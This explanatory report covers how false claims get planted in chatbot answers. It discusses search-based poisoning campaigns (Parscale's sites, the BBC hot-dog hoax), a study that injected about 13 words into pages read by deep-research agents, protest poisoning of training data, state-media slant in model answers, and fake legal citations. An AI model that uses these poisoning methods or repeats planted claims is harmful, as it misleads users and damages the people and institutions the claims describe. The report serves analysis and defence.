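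Responsible Statecraft reported that the contract, initially worth $6 million, promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) found that the contract's value rose to $9 million in December, while Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts it at $46.5 million. The work also includes social media, podcasts and advertising, so only part of the money goes towards influencing chatbots.

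The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* identified 11 websites, including a law blog, two fact-checking sites and a site about the US-Israeli alliance called Allyvia. Drop Site News describes one article claiming that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations and another casting doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl. Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was trying to influence chatbots, but said he was correcting false claims by Iran and had disclosed everything in his filings. Much of the material argues for a point of view, so not every article is a planted claim.

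Reporters have found mixed evidence of an effect. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the sites. Drop Site News later asked Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source, and Microsoft's Copilot also cited Parscale's sites. The two outlets tested different chatbots, so the results do not show that the campaign had become more effective. Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" but declined to provide data.

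The Perplexity answer suggests retrieval, because the chatbot listed the page it had used. Drop Site News also bases its claim of success on an analysis of training data. Finding the sites' pages in a corpus would show that the text was included, but showing that it changed a model's answers would require separate evidence, such as a comparison of models trained with and without those pages.

All the sites carry a notice at the bottom of the page that Clock Tower X runs them on Israel's behalf. The notice satisfies a law written for people who visit the sites, but someone who reads only a chatbot's summary won't see it unless the chatbot includes it.

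### Businesses and a hot-dog champion

Companies have paid for years to rank higher in search results, and some now also pay to appear in chatbot answers. Marketers call the newer practice generative engine optimisation. Most of it promotes real products without making false claims, but the same methods can spread an invented claim.

In February 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed how easily a false claim can be planted in chatbot answers. He spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating his ranking, while Claude "wasn't fooled". Some answers mentioned that the article might be a joke. After Germain added the words "this is not satire",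 the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the experiment on his blog under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026). The title was wrong about the route, since no developer could have trained and released a new model in a day. The chatbots had found Germain's page through search, and found little else because nobody had written seriously about the subject. Press coverage soon filled this data void. A reader of the blog reported that Grok now described the page as a deliberate fake, although it still called Germain the "self-proclaimed" champion.

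A comment on someone else's website can be enough to plant a claim. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this on three open research agents, which run many searches and write a report with sources. They asked the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Pages written by users, mostly on Reddit, made up 17% to 23% of the web addresses the agents found, and the same pages kept appearing for differently worded questions.

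The researchers then simulated an attack without posting anything online. They intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the summary of one frequently found page, recommending a business or product that does not exist. For an agent called Co-STORM, the altered page turned up in 60.6% of runs. In 50.6% of those, the report named the fictitious entry:

0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307, or about 31% of all reports

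The study's success rates of 38% to 51% for the three agents cover only runs in which the altered page turned up, as its introduction makes clear. The overall success rate is therefore lower, although the abstract describes these figures as shares of all reports.

The planted text worked better on some topics than others. When the altered page appeared, the agents passed on an invented roadside assistance service in two thirds or more of their reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. In another test, with 460 questions about medical supplements, a single altered page led Co-STORM to recommend a non-existent compound 10% of the time. Marketers have targeted a Reddit forum on supplements in practice, and its moderators changed their rules after recognising this.

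These results probably overstate the risk for the best commercial systems. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, and the researchers did not attack any commercial research tool. They did compare the sources that two such tools cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only three of 748 in OpenAI's version, so an attacker would have far fewer opportunities there. None of the 11 topics concerned law, but someone who wanted to misreport a ruling could use the same method on a forum page that agents often consult.

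Google has responded by changing its spam policies to explicitly ban manipulating its AI answers, India TV reports. Google calls this a clarification of existing policy. Google can demote pages that break the rule, but other companies' chatbots may still find them.

Whether a practice counts as marketing or manipulation depends partly on who is describing it. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same practice "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign".

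### Protesters who publish nonsense

Some people plant false text to make future AI models too unreliable to sell, because they object to companies using writing and art without permission. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that commercial chatbots are hard to damage because developers filter their data. Specialised systems in hospitals, banks or government agencies may be easier to damage, because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. The protest could therefore harm people unconnected to the companies it targets.

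The most prominent group is a Reddit forum that started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after a bite from his vice president, J. D. Vance, who was supposedly 205 years old. For a time, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo included the claim that Trump had died of rabies on that date, without the absurd details that would have alerted a reader to the joke.

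The false answer is much more likely to have come from retrieval than from training, because it appeared in a search summary and was soon gone. AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" the story, which could suggest training. Reddit says it uses moderators and language models to remove coordinated fake posts, but it has left this forum alone because the content is "clearly satire". That may be reasonable for human readers, but an AI summary can present a satirical post as news.

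Other protesters target training data directly, using tools such as Poison Fountain and Nepenthes to serve false text to crawlers. A little of this text has reached Common Crawl and FineWeb, but nobody has shown that it changed a model's answers.

### Has any campaign changed what a model learned?

None of these cases shows that a deliberate campaign changed what a commercial model had learned. Search explains the hot-dog ranking and almost certainly explains the Trump hoax, the Volnoye answers and the citations of Parscale's sites. The NewsGuard audit and the 17 false answers without Pravda links are harder to classify, but neither provides positive evidence that the models learned the false claims in training.

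Planting claims through search also takes less work. Germain needed one page and less than a day, whereas an attacker trying to shift a model's answers through pretraining might need millions of pages. Attackers who use search can also check their results immediately and rewrite pages that fail.

Campaigns may still have affected training. Volume is unlikely to be the Pravda network's main obstacle. Even at 100 tokens per article, 3.6 million articles would contain 360 million tokens, about 700 times the amount that shifted a brand preference in the pretraining experiments. But the network divides its output among many stories, much of it is copied, and filters remove most web pages before training. Instruction tuning may then weaken any remaining effect, as it did with the brand preferences. The network's size is therefore weak evidence that models have learned any particular falsehood.

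The audits could easily have missed such an effect. Alyukov and colleagues tested chatbots through their ordinary web interfaces, with search available, to see what users see. With search on, a model may find a fact-check that keeps it from repeating a falsehood it learned in training, or it may find a false page and repeat a claim it would never have produced from memory.

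## Does state control of the media already change what models say?

State control of the media probably makes commercial models describe some governments more favourably, especially when people ask in those countries' own languages. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) provides the main evidence, from six studies. The studies measure slant, not false facts, and the researchers believe the influence has so far been unintentional. Still, this is the strongest sign yet that government-controlled text has affected what commercial models learned in training. Retrieval is an unlikely explanation because the tested models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, do not search the web unless connected to a search tool.

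The researchers acknowledge that none of the six studies is conclusive on its own. Five concern China, where the government's control of the press has effects that outsiders can measure. The sixth tests for the same pattern in 37 other countries.

### State text in training data

The researchers call news that the Chinese state scripts or selects "state-coordinated media." They collected 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They then looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. Two assistants checked pairs just above the threshold. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one document had copied the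 other or both had copied a common source, and the other assistant put the figure at 95%.

About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would leave most of them in the corpus. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matching pages shared passages with the state text rather than reprinting it in full. The researchers think this is mainly because standard official wording has spread across the Chinese internet.

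Waight and colleagues report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but they counted the matches by shared wording and the Wikipedia pages by web address. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1, which is the fairer figure. The subtitle of *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, says that "significant portions of AI training material reflect national propaganda". That is too broad, because the matches make up 1.64% of the Chinese part of one open corpus. A matching page also may not support the government, since a critical article can quote an official slogan.

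OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorised state wording. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated articles and a similar number typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it produced a near copy of the rest. Five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

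To test whether official slogans are so formulaic that a model could guess their endings, the researchers counted how each opening continued in a sample of Chinese web text. Only 6% of the state openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, many of which were standard website disclaimers. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, so the models had probably seen them in training. The test does not show how much state media the models trained on, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise. It also does not show that the text affected the models' opinions.

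### Training a model on scripted news

To test for such an effect, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
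- general web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, after removing pages that shared wording with state-coordinated media.

Each copy then received the same instruction tuning, almost all of it in English. The researchers asked the models, in Chinese, 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the original model's answer. After 6,400 training examples, the model trained on scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less.

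Each example could contain up to 512 tokens, so 6,400 examples contain at most 3.3 million tokens. That is within the range that shifted brand preferences in the pretraining experiments by Graf and colleagues. The experiments are otherwise hard to compare, because Llama was trained on the Chinese text at the end of its pretraining, when new text probably has more influence.

The table summarises how the models answered two of the questions after training on up to 64,000 examples.

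| Additional training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government is committed to keeping them so |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but there are problems, such as candidates needing government approval |
| General Chinese web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system |

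The paper highlights the question about autocracy, where the answers differ in line with its argument. The answers to the question about elections, in the supplement, fit the argument less well. The answer from the model trained on ordinary state-controlled news mentioned the need for government approval, while the answer from the model trained on general web pages falsely claimed that China has a multi-party electoral system. Individual answers are therefore weak evidence, and the average over all 144 questions is more informative.

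The training also affected answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with the simplified Chinese of the training text, and weaker in languages such as Spanish and Russian. The researchers could use this difference to look for the same influence in commercial models. If state media had affected those models, they should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English.

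### The same question in Chinese and English

In a preregistered test, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in the same language, and nine assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which language each was originally written in. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

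The researchers repeated the comparison with more models and used a language model to judge the answers. It judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The gap was larger in each company's more capable model. Correcting the results with a sample of human judgements made little difference.

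Several of the models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Chinese state media might explain this difference because it often defends other authoritarian governments, whereas national pride would not explain a more favourable account of North Korea.

These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. Even if both answers were critical and differed only slightly, one would still count as more favourable. The researchers also wrote the questions, and many were blunt, such as whether a named leader is a dictator.

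To check whether ordinary users would see the same difference, the researchers tested the models on 822 real requests from WildChat and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In a separate sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, about half of the users asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, so any slant in the answers could reach readers who never saw the chatbot.

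### Press freedom in 37 countries

The last study tests whether the pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one country's media probably dominates a model's training data in that language. Vietnamese and Danish meet this threshold, but Spanish does not. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with press freedom scores from Reporters Without Borders.

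In countries with a less free press, the models tended to give more favourable answers in the national language than in English. In countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the two languages or were more critical in the national one. The differences were much smaller for questions about leaders, especially in the Claude models, which often avoid judging politicians.

These audits all used models that are now old. The GPT-3.5 answers date from November 2023, and the researchers questioned the models about the 37 countries in early 2025. Waight and colleagues have since repeated three of the studies on models available in 2026 and published the results on a companion website. Across 38 countries, press freedom and favourable answers in the national language had a correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every newer model still described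 China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed many more of the memorised phrases, both state phrases and ordinary web phrases. The increase probably reflects the models' larger size and does not show that their training data contained more state media.

The replication makes it less likely that the pattern was a quirk of early chatbots. But the same team ran it using the same approach, so the cause is still uncertain.

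### Could something else explain the pattern?

Language and culture are the most obvious alternative explanation, but they don't seem to account for the whole pattern. People who write in Vietnamese may think better of Vietnam than people who write in English do, regardless of what the government tells newspapers to print. If national feeling were the whole explanation, models should also praise Denmark more in Danish, but they show no such tendency for the freest countries. The Llama experiment also points to an effect of state media, because all three sets of documents were in Chinese and the scripted news had the largest effect.

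That experiment cannot fully separate culture from state control, though. Even general Chinese web pages made the model more favourable to China. This may partly reflect what Chinese people think and partly reflect censorship, which removes criticism from ordinary websites as well as newspapers.

The comparison between countries is only a correlation. Countries with less press freedom also differ from freer ones in wealth, region and the amount of text in their languages. A model might give bland, positive answers in a language it has seen little of. The researchers tested this by asking about the United States in the same languages, and the link with press freedom mostly disappeared. The original pattern held with other measures of press freedom and when they compared answers with Spanish instead of English. It held for three of the four models when they compared answers with Chinese. None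 of these checks holds a country's wealth or the amount of text in its language constant, so differences other than press freedom could still contribute.

In a published report, a referee for *Nature* criticised the Llama experiment for training a small model on almost nothing but propaganda. Commercial corpora mix such text with neutral and critical writing. The researchers concede that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism and that nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles their training. They found the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer but smaller model. The effect shrank when they did the instruction tuning in Chinese instead of English. Commercial developers post-train their models in many languages, so the experiment may overstate how much of the effect survives in a finished product.

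The same referee called the main finding unsurprising and noted that earlier researchers had shown that chatbots' political answers vary with language. The paper also describes it as predictable that training a model on pro-government text makes it more pro-government. Its new contribution is to link the difference between languages to state media, and the comparison of scripted news with other state-controlled news supports that link.

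Outside criticism is scarce so far. *State media control influences LLMs*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that the paper's criteria apply equally to American national narratives in English sources. The post does not test a model, but it is a useful reminder that English answers are not a neutral standard. The audits show that answers differ between languages, but they do not show which answer is closer to the truth.

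### A favourable tone is not a false fact

The judging model chose which of two answers reflected more positively on a country. Nobody scored the answers for accuracy, and a favourable answer can be the more accurate one. The studies therefore do not show that state media makes commercial models misreport a statute or a court decision. Still, tone and fact can overlap when the answer is about institutions. Whether China's local elections are fair is partly a judgement, but it also depends on facts, such as whether candidates need government approval.

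A smaller study in the paper's supplement comes closer to testing institutional facts. The researchers asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, how old a child should be for each dose of various vaccines. Countries set their own schedules, but the question didn't name a country. When the official local age for a dose differed from the American one, the models gave the American age 51% to 69% of the time.

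The models were more likely to give the local age when most speakers of the language lived in that country. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o would do so 8% of the time for a country with 60% of a language's speakers, and 16.8% of the time for one with 98%. Even at 16.8%, a parent asking in the national language would usually get an answer that differed from the local health authority's advice. American health officials presumably did not publish their schedule to influence answers in other languages, so the vaccine results suggest that a widely repeated official text can displace a less common one without propaganda or censorship.

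### Influence without intent

Waight and colleagues call the mechanism "conceptually similar" to data poisoning, although it need not involve any intent to influence a model. In both cases, someone with an interest in the subject controls part of the training text, and the model repeats the message without its source. The Chinese case is not data poisoning, because the government wrote its scripts for newspaper readers, and nearly all the articles in the study appeared before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If a government wrote the same articles to influence models, that would be data poisoning, but the text might look the same.

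A government can censor critical pages as well as publish favourable ones, so its own account makes up a larger share of what a crawler finds. Most poisoners, including outside campaigns such as the Pravda network, can add pages but cannot make other publishers remove theirs.

The finding gives governments another reason to control the media. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) concludes that investments in state-run media "are paying dividends in the age of AI". State outlets can afford to publish without a paywall, while many independent newspapers charge readers, block AI crawlers or sue AI companies. Governments probably benefit most at home, because the effect is strongest in the national language. A foreign chatbot that a government does not regulate may repeat the official account to that government's citizens. The effect on people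 abroad who ask in English is likely to be smaller.

Companies, interest groups and religious organisations could have similar influence. The researchers expect it to be strongest when an institution publishes a large amount of text, repeats its main ideas in the same words, and uses a language that is rare in training data and spoken mostly in one country. By this reasoning, an agency in a small country could considerably influence how models describe its decisions, because few other people write about them in the country's language.

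Developers could hide the difference between languages, for example by having a model translate every question into English before answering. The researchers warn that this would leave the institutional influence in place. It would also make the slant harder to notice, since users could no longer find it by asking the same question in several languages.

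## Who is harmed when a planted claim enters research?

A planted claim can harm the person who relies on it, the person or organisation it describes, and readers of later work that repeats it. In most documented cases of false AI answers causing such harm, the model made something up rather than repeating a planted claim. These cases still show how a planted claim could enter research and where it might spread, because a lawyer who files a brief without looking up its citations will miss a planted ruling as easily as an invented one.

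### People who rely on the answer

The best records come from courts, because judges write down what went wrong. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in cases where someone relied on material invented by an AI model. Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) that Charlotin had found 2,334 such decisions by 23 November 2026. Eleven months earlier the total was about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

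The number of new cases may now be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the drop largely to better models and tools. The latest figures may still rise as he finds more decisions. The database grew by more than 1,600 cases over the same period, but the quarterly figures total only 1,390, so more than 200 of the additions were probably older cases.

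Most of the cases involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Penalties range from a warning to the loss of an argument or a whole case. Charlotin lists an Iowa appeal in which the court treated a self-represented litigant's points as waived because the litigant cited no valid authority for them.

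A client can also lose a case because of a lawyer's mistake. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York entered a default judgment against a trademark defendant whose lawyer had repeatedly cited cases that did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in one brief were invented. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The judge was punishing bad faith after several warnings, so a client would not normally lose a case over a single wrong citation.

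Officials' research can affect people who have no say in it. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service in England decided to continue prosecuting a boy over an offence he allegedly committed at 11. She cited a nonexistent ruling three times in her written record of the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The boy's lawyers noticed the error only in October, when the service disclosed the record. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search. The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not changed the outcome.

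That case became the 101st in the barrister Matthew Lee's register of confirmed, likely and disputed UK cases. Lee had announced the hundredth days earlier in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). He warned that the real number may be higher because many lower courts do not publish their decisions, according to UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court*.

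Many more people use these tools than appear in any register. Hicks cites a 2026 industry survey in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI at work. In another survey that summer, 96% of summer associates (law students hired between academic years) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. More than 40 million people use ChatGPT for health information, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org.

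Neither these figures nor the court databases measure how often people check the answers. The figures measure use, and the databases contain only errors that somebody caught. Answers from specialised tools also need checking. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

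### People and organisations the claim describes

A false claim can harm someone who has never used a chatbot that repeats it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI search summary containing the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The company alleged that customers had cancelled contracts because of the claim. Wolf River blamed Google's software rather than a poisoner, but a competitor might want to plant this kind of falsehood.

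In an earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost. In 2023, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. The summary falsely claimed that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling the group's money, although it had nothing to do with him. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because ChatGPT's warnings about errors would have kept a reasonable reader from taking the answer as fact, Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault, and he had suffered no damage. The journalist had checked the claim and not published it. The result might be different if a journalist believed such an answer and published it.

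Courts and agencies are also harmed, because an invented ruling credits them with a decision they never made. The reference number in the English prosecutor's record was in the Court of Appeal's format, and the false bushfire posts misreported what the New South Wales police had done. A reader who trusts the institution may act on a rule that does not exist, or blame the institution for it.

Institutions also lose time. Korean judges told the Korea JoongAng Daily, in *No precedent for this*, that they now have to look up precedents they would once have trusted without checking. In one patent case, the plaintiff's lawyer, who had 27 years of experience, cited eight precedents that were all fictitious.

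A victim of a planted claim would find it hard to prove where the claim came from. The victim may never see the chatbot answer that repeats it, because chatbots answer each user privately and may answer the next one differently. If the model learned the false claim in training, there is no link to the source, and outsiders cannot search a commercial developer's training data for the page. A victim who did find the page would still have to show that it caused the answer and that its author meant to influence a model.

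A chatbot that uses retrieval may link to the planted page, and the victim might then be able to sue over the page itself without proving anything about the model. This helps little if the page's author is anonymous or lives abroad. A page can also cause a model to give false answers without naming anyone who could sue, for example by misstating a statute.

### How a false claim spreads and loses its source

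A claim can pass from a chatbot's answer into later training data as follows:

1. A model gives the false claim in an answer, sometimes without a source.
2. A user puts the claim in a report, paper or court filing under the user's own name.
3. A journal, court or employer publishes the work online.
4. Other writers cite that work instead of the original page, which they may never have seen.
5. Search engines find the new pages, and crawlers save them. A developer may then include them in the training corpus of a later model.

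At each step, the claim can gain a more trustworthy source. A reader who would ignore an anonymous blog may accept a journal article, and a reader who finds three articles may not realise that they all depend on the blog. Documented cases cover different parts of this cycle, but none covers all of it.

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is an accident that resembles poisoning. The phrase sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s. Digitisation had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it.

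To test whether language models had learned the phrase, the researchers gave them passages from the original papers to complete. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce it, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. After comparing what was known about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl.

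This is good evidence that false text reached the models through training, but weaker evidence that the models put it into papers. A model that completes a memorised passage with the phrase may never suggest it to a chemist. The papers from 2017 and 2019 also predate GPT-3, so at least some authors made the mistake without it. The newer models could have learned the phrase from the old scans, recent papers, or news articles about the error. As Snoswell and colleagues point out, a filter that removed every page with the phrase would also remove the articles that explain the error.

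Journals gave the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" authority by publishing it. Reviewers and editors at several journals let it through, according to Retraction Watch (2025). Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024 after finding several problems, including nonstandard phrases. Elsevier at first defended another paper because the journal's editor accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", though the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

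Bixonimania, by contrast, was a deliberate hoax. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented this eye condition, supposedly caused by blue light from screens, to show her students how information gets into language models. She described the experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She mentioned the disease in blogs and posted preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) under the name of a fictitious scientist at a fictitious university. In one preprint, she wrote that the whole paper was made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements.

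When a user described pink eyelids, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania, the invented disease, after the user had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen. The people most likely to hear of it were therefore those whose symptoms had no obvious explanation.

Three researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted their paper after the hoax came to light. Before the retraction, a reader checking a chatbot's answer could have found a peer-reviewed article that described bixonimania as an emerging condition.

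Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, but she describes no measurement of this in the interview. She also thinks the hoax reached the models through Common Crawl. But she said she noticed "immediately" that the blogs had been picked up, which is more consistent with search than with training, and she did not mention any test with search switched off. The case shows that a planted claim can pass from the web into chatbot answers and into a journal, but it does not show that any model learned the claim in training.

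Court orders can give false text even more authority, because people have to obey them. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as sources of fabricated or misdescribed rulings. A month earlier, a court in Québec annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities.

A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order that contained a nonexistent appellate decision, invented passages of legislation, and statements from people who do not exist. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool to draft it. The judge called the errors "clerical", but in October the appeals court reassigned the case and threw out the judge's injunction.

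Even a decision that exposes a false citation can help spread it. The English prosecutor's invented ruling now appears by name in a High Court judgment and in press reports about it. Publishers of legal databases have to decide how to display such citations so that readers don't mistake them for real cases. A crawler that saves the judgment will save the correction along with the false citation, but a model might retain the citation better than the correction, though none of these court cases shows that this has happened.

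### Where a falsehood meets little competition

People who ask about obscure institutions, or who ask in smaller languages, are probably at greater risk because data voids are more common in both cases. A small regulator may have few pages about it besides its own, and few readers who would notice a mistake. Someone who planted a false claim in a small language might benefit from the same shortage of competing text that Waight and colleagues expected to help state media. In the continued-pretraining experiments, however, obscure facts were not always the easiest to falsify.

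Checking a claim is also harder for some people than for others. Hicks points out that US federal court filings are collected in one place, but most cases are in state courts, whose records are harder to gather. Commercial services that show whether a later court has overturned a ruling require a paid subscription. A large law firm can check a claim about a state court in minutes, but a tenant fighting an eviction without a lawyer may not be able to check it at all. According to an analysis by LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, 60% of the cases in the US part of Charlotin's database involve people without lawyers (summarised in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*).

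Specialist models carry a different risk, because a false document may be the only one in a narrow corpus about a minor ruling. It could then remain in the corpus, like the official EU errors that Gracia found in a legal training collection. Professionals may also trust a specialist model more than a general chatbot and check its output less, though none of the court cases above measures this.

### Does hallucination already do more damage?

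Today, hallucination does far more visible damage than planted claims, so it is the first concern for a lawyer who wants to avoid mistakes. LawDistrict counted 3,609 errors in the US court cases, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. Charlotin does not consider even these a major problem, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Nobody has documented a comparable number of planted claims in court filings.

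Frequency is a poor measure of the harm planted claims can do, because a planted claim can give many people the same false answer, whereas hallucinated errors tend to vary. Kalai and colleagues, for example, got three different wrong dates from one model for the same person's birthday. Suppose that 1,000 people ask whether an agency has fined a company that it has never fined, and 50 get a false answer. If the model invents each answer, some of the 50 may read about a fine, others about a lawsuit, and others about a different company's offence. If the model repeats a planted claim, all 50 may read that the agency fined the company, and the competitor who planted the claim benefits each time. If the 50 then compare answers, they may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

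This contrast has exceptions. Several models completed the same passages with "vegetative electron microscopy", an error nobody planted. A planted claim can also come out garbled, as happened with the wrong arrest figures in the bushfire experiment. Still, someone who plants a claim chooses who benefits, while an accidental error favours a particular company or government only by chance.

Planted claims can also survive a search for their source, which catches most claims that a model invents. A lawyer who searches for an invented ruling finds nothing, but someone who searched for bixonimania would have found blogs, preprints and, for a while, a journal article. A planted misreading of a real ruling would be harder still to catch, because the case name, date and court would all be correct. Models already make this kind of mistake without planted data, as the 26% of errors that misdescribed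 real cases show.

If Charlotin is right that better tools are reducing the number of invented citations, planted claims may make up a larger share of the errors that remain. Connecting a model to a database of real cases helps prevent invented ones, but the model can still repeat a planted article's false account of a real case. Users who rarely see an invented citation may also become less careful about checking the rest of the answer.

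## How can someone using a model for research notice a planted claim?

A user cannot tell from a single answer whether someone planted a falsehood or the model generated it on its own. The user first needs to find out whether the claim is false. Finding out where it came from is usually harder, and a lawyer or reporter who only wants to avoid repeating an error doesn't need to know.

A user who can't check where a chatbot got a claim can still check the claim itself against a court's records, but people sometimes confuse the two. Columbia Journalism Review quotes Nick Cleveland-Stout, a Quincy Institute researcher who wrote about the fake US think tank, warning about claims that have entered a chatbot's training data: "You won't be able to fact-check it." That is true only of the claim's source.

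### Checking one claim

In a made-up example, a researcher asks a chatbot about a ferry company and gets the answer that a court annulled the company's licence in 2023. Either the claim is true, or the court heard a complaint about the licence that year but only ordered the regulator to review it.

**1. The researcher looks for the official record.** They search the court's own database under the company's registered name, then look up the licence in the regulator's register. An annulled licence should be missing from the register or marked as annulled, unless the company won an appeal or obtained a new one. If the ruling annuls the licence, the claim is true, and only a later appeal could change that. If the ruling orders a review, the claim is false, even if many chatbots repeat it. Finding nothing is less conclusive, because some courts publish only some of their rulings. The researcher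 can then call the court's registry, and should leave the claim out if nobody can confirm it.

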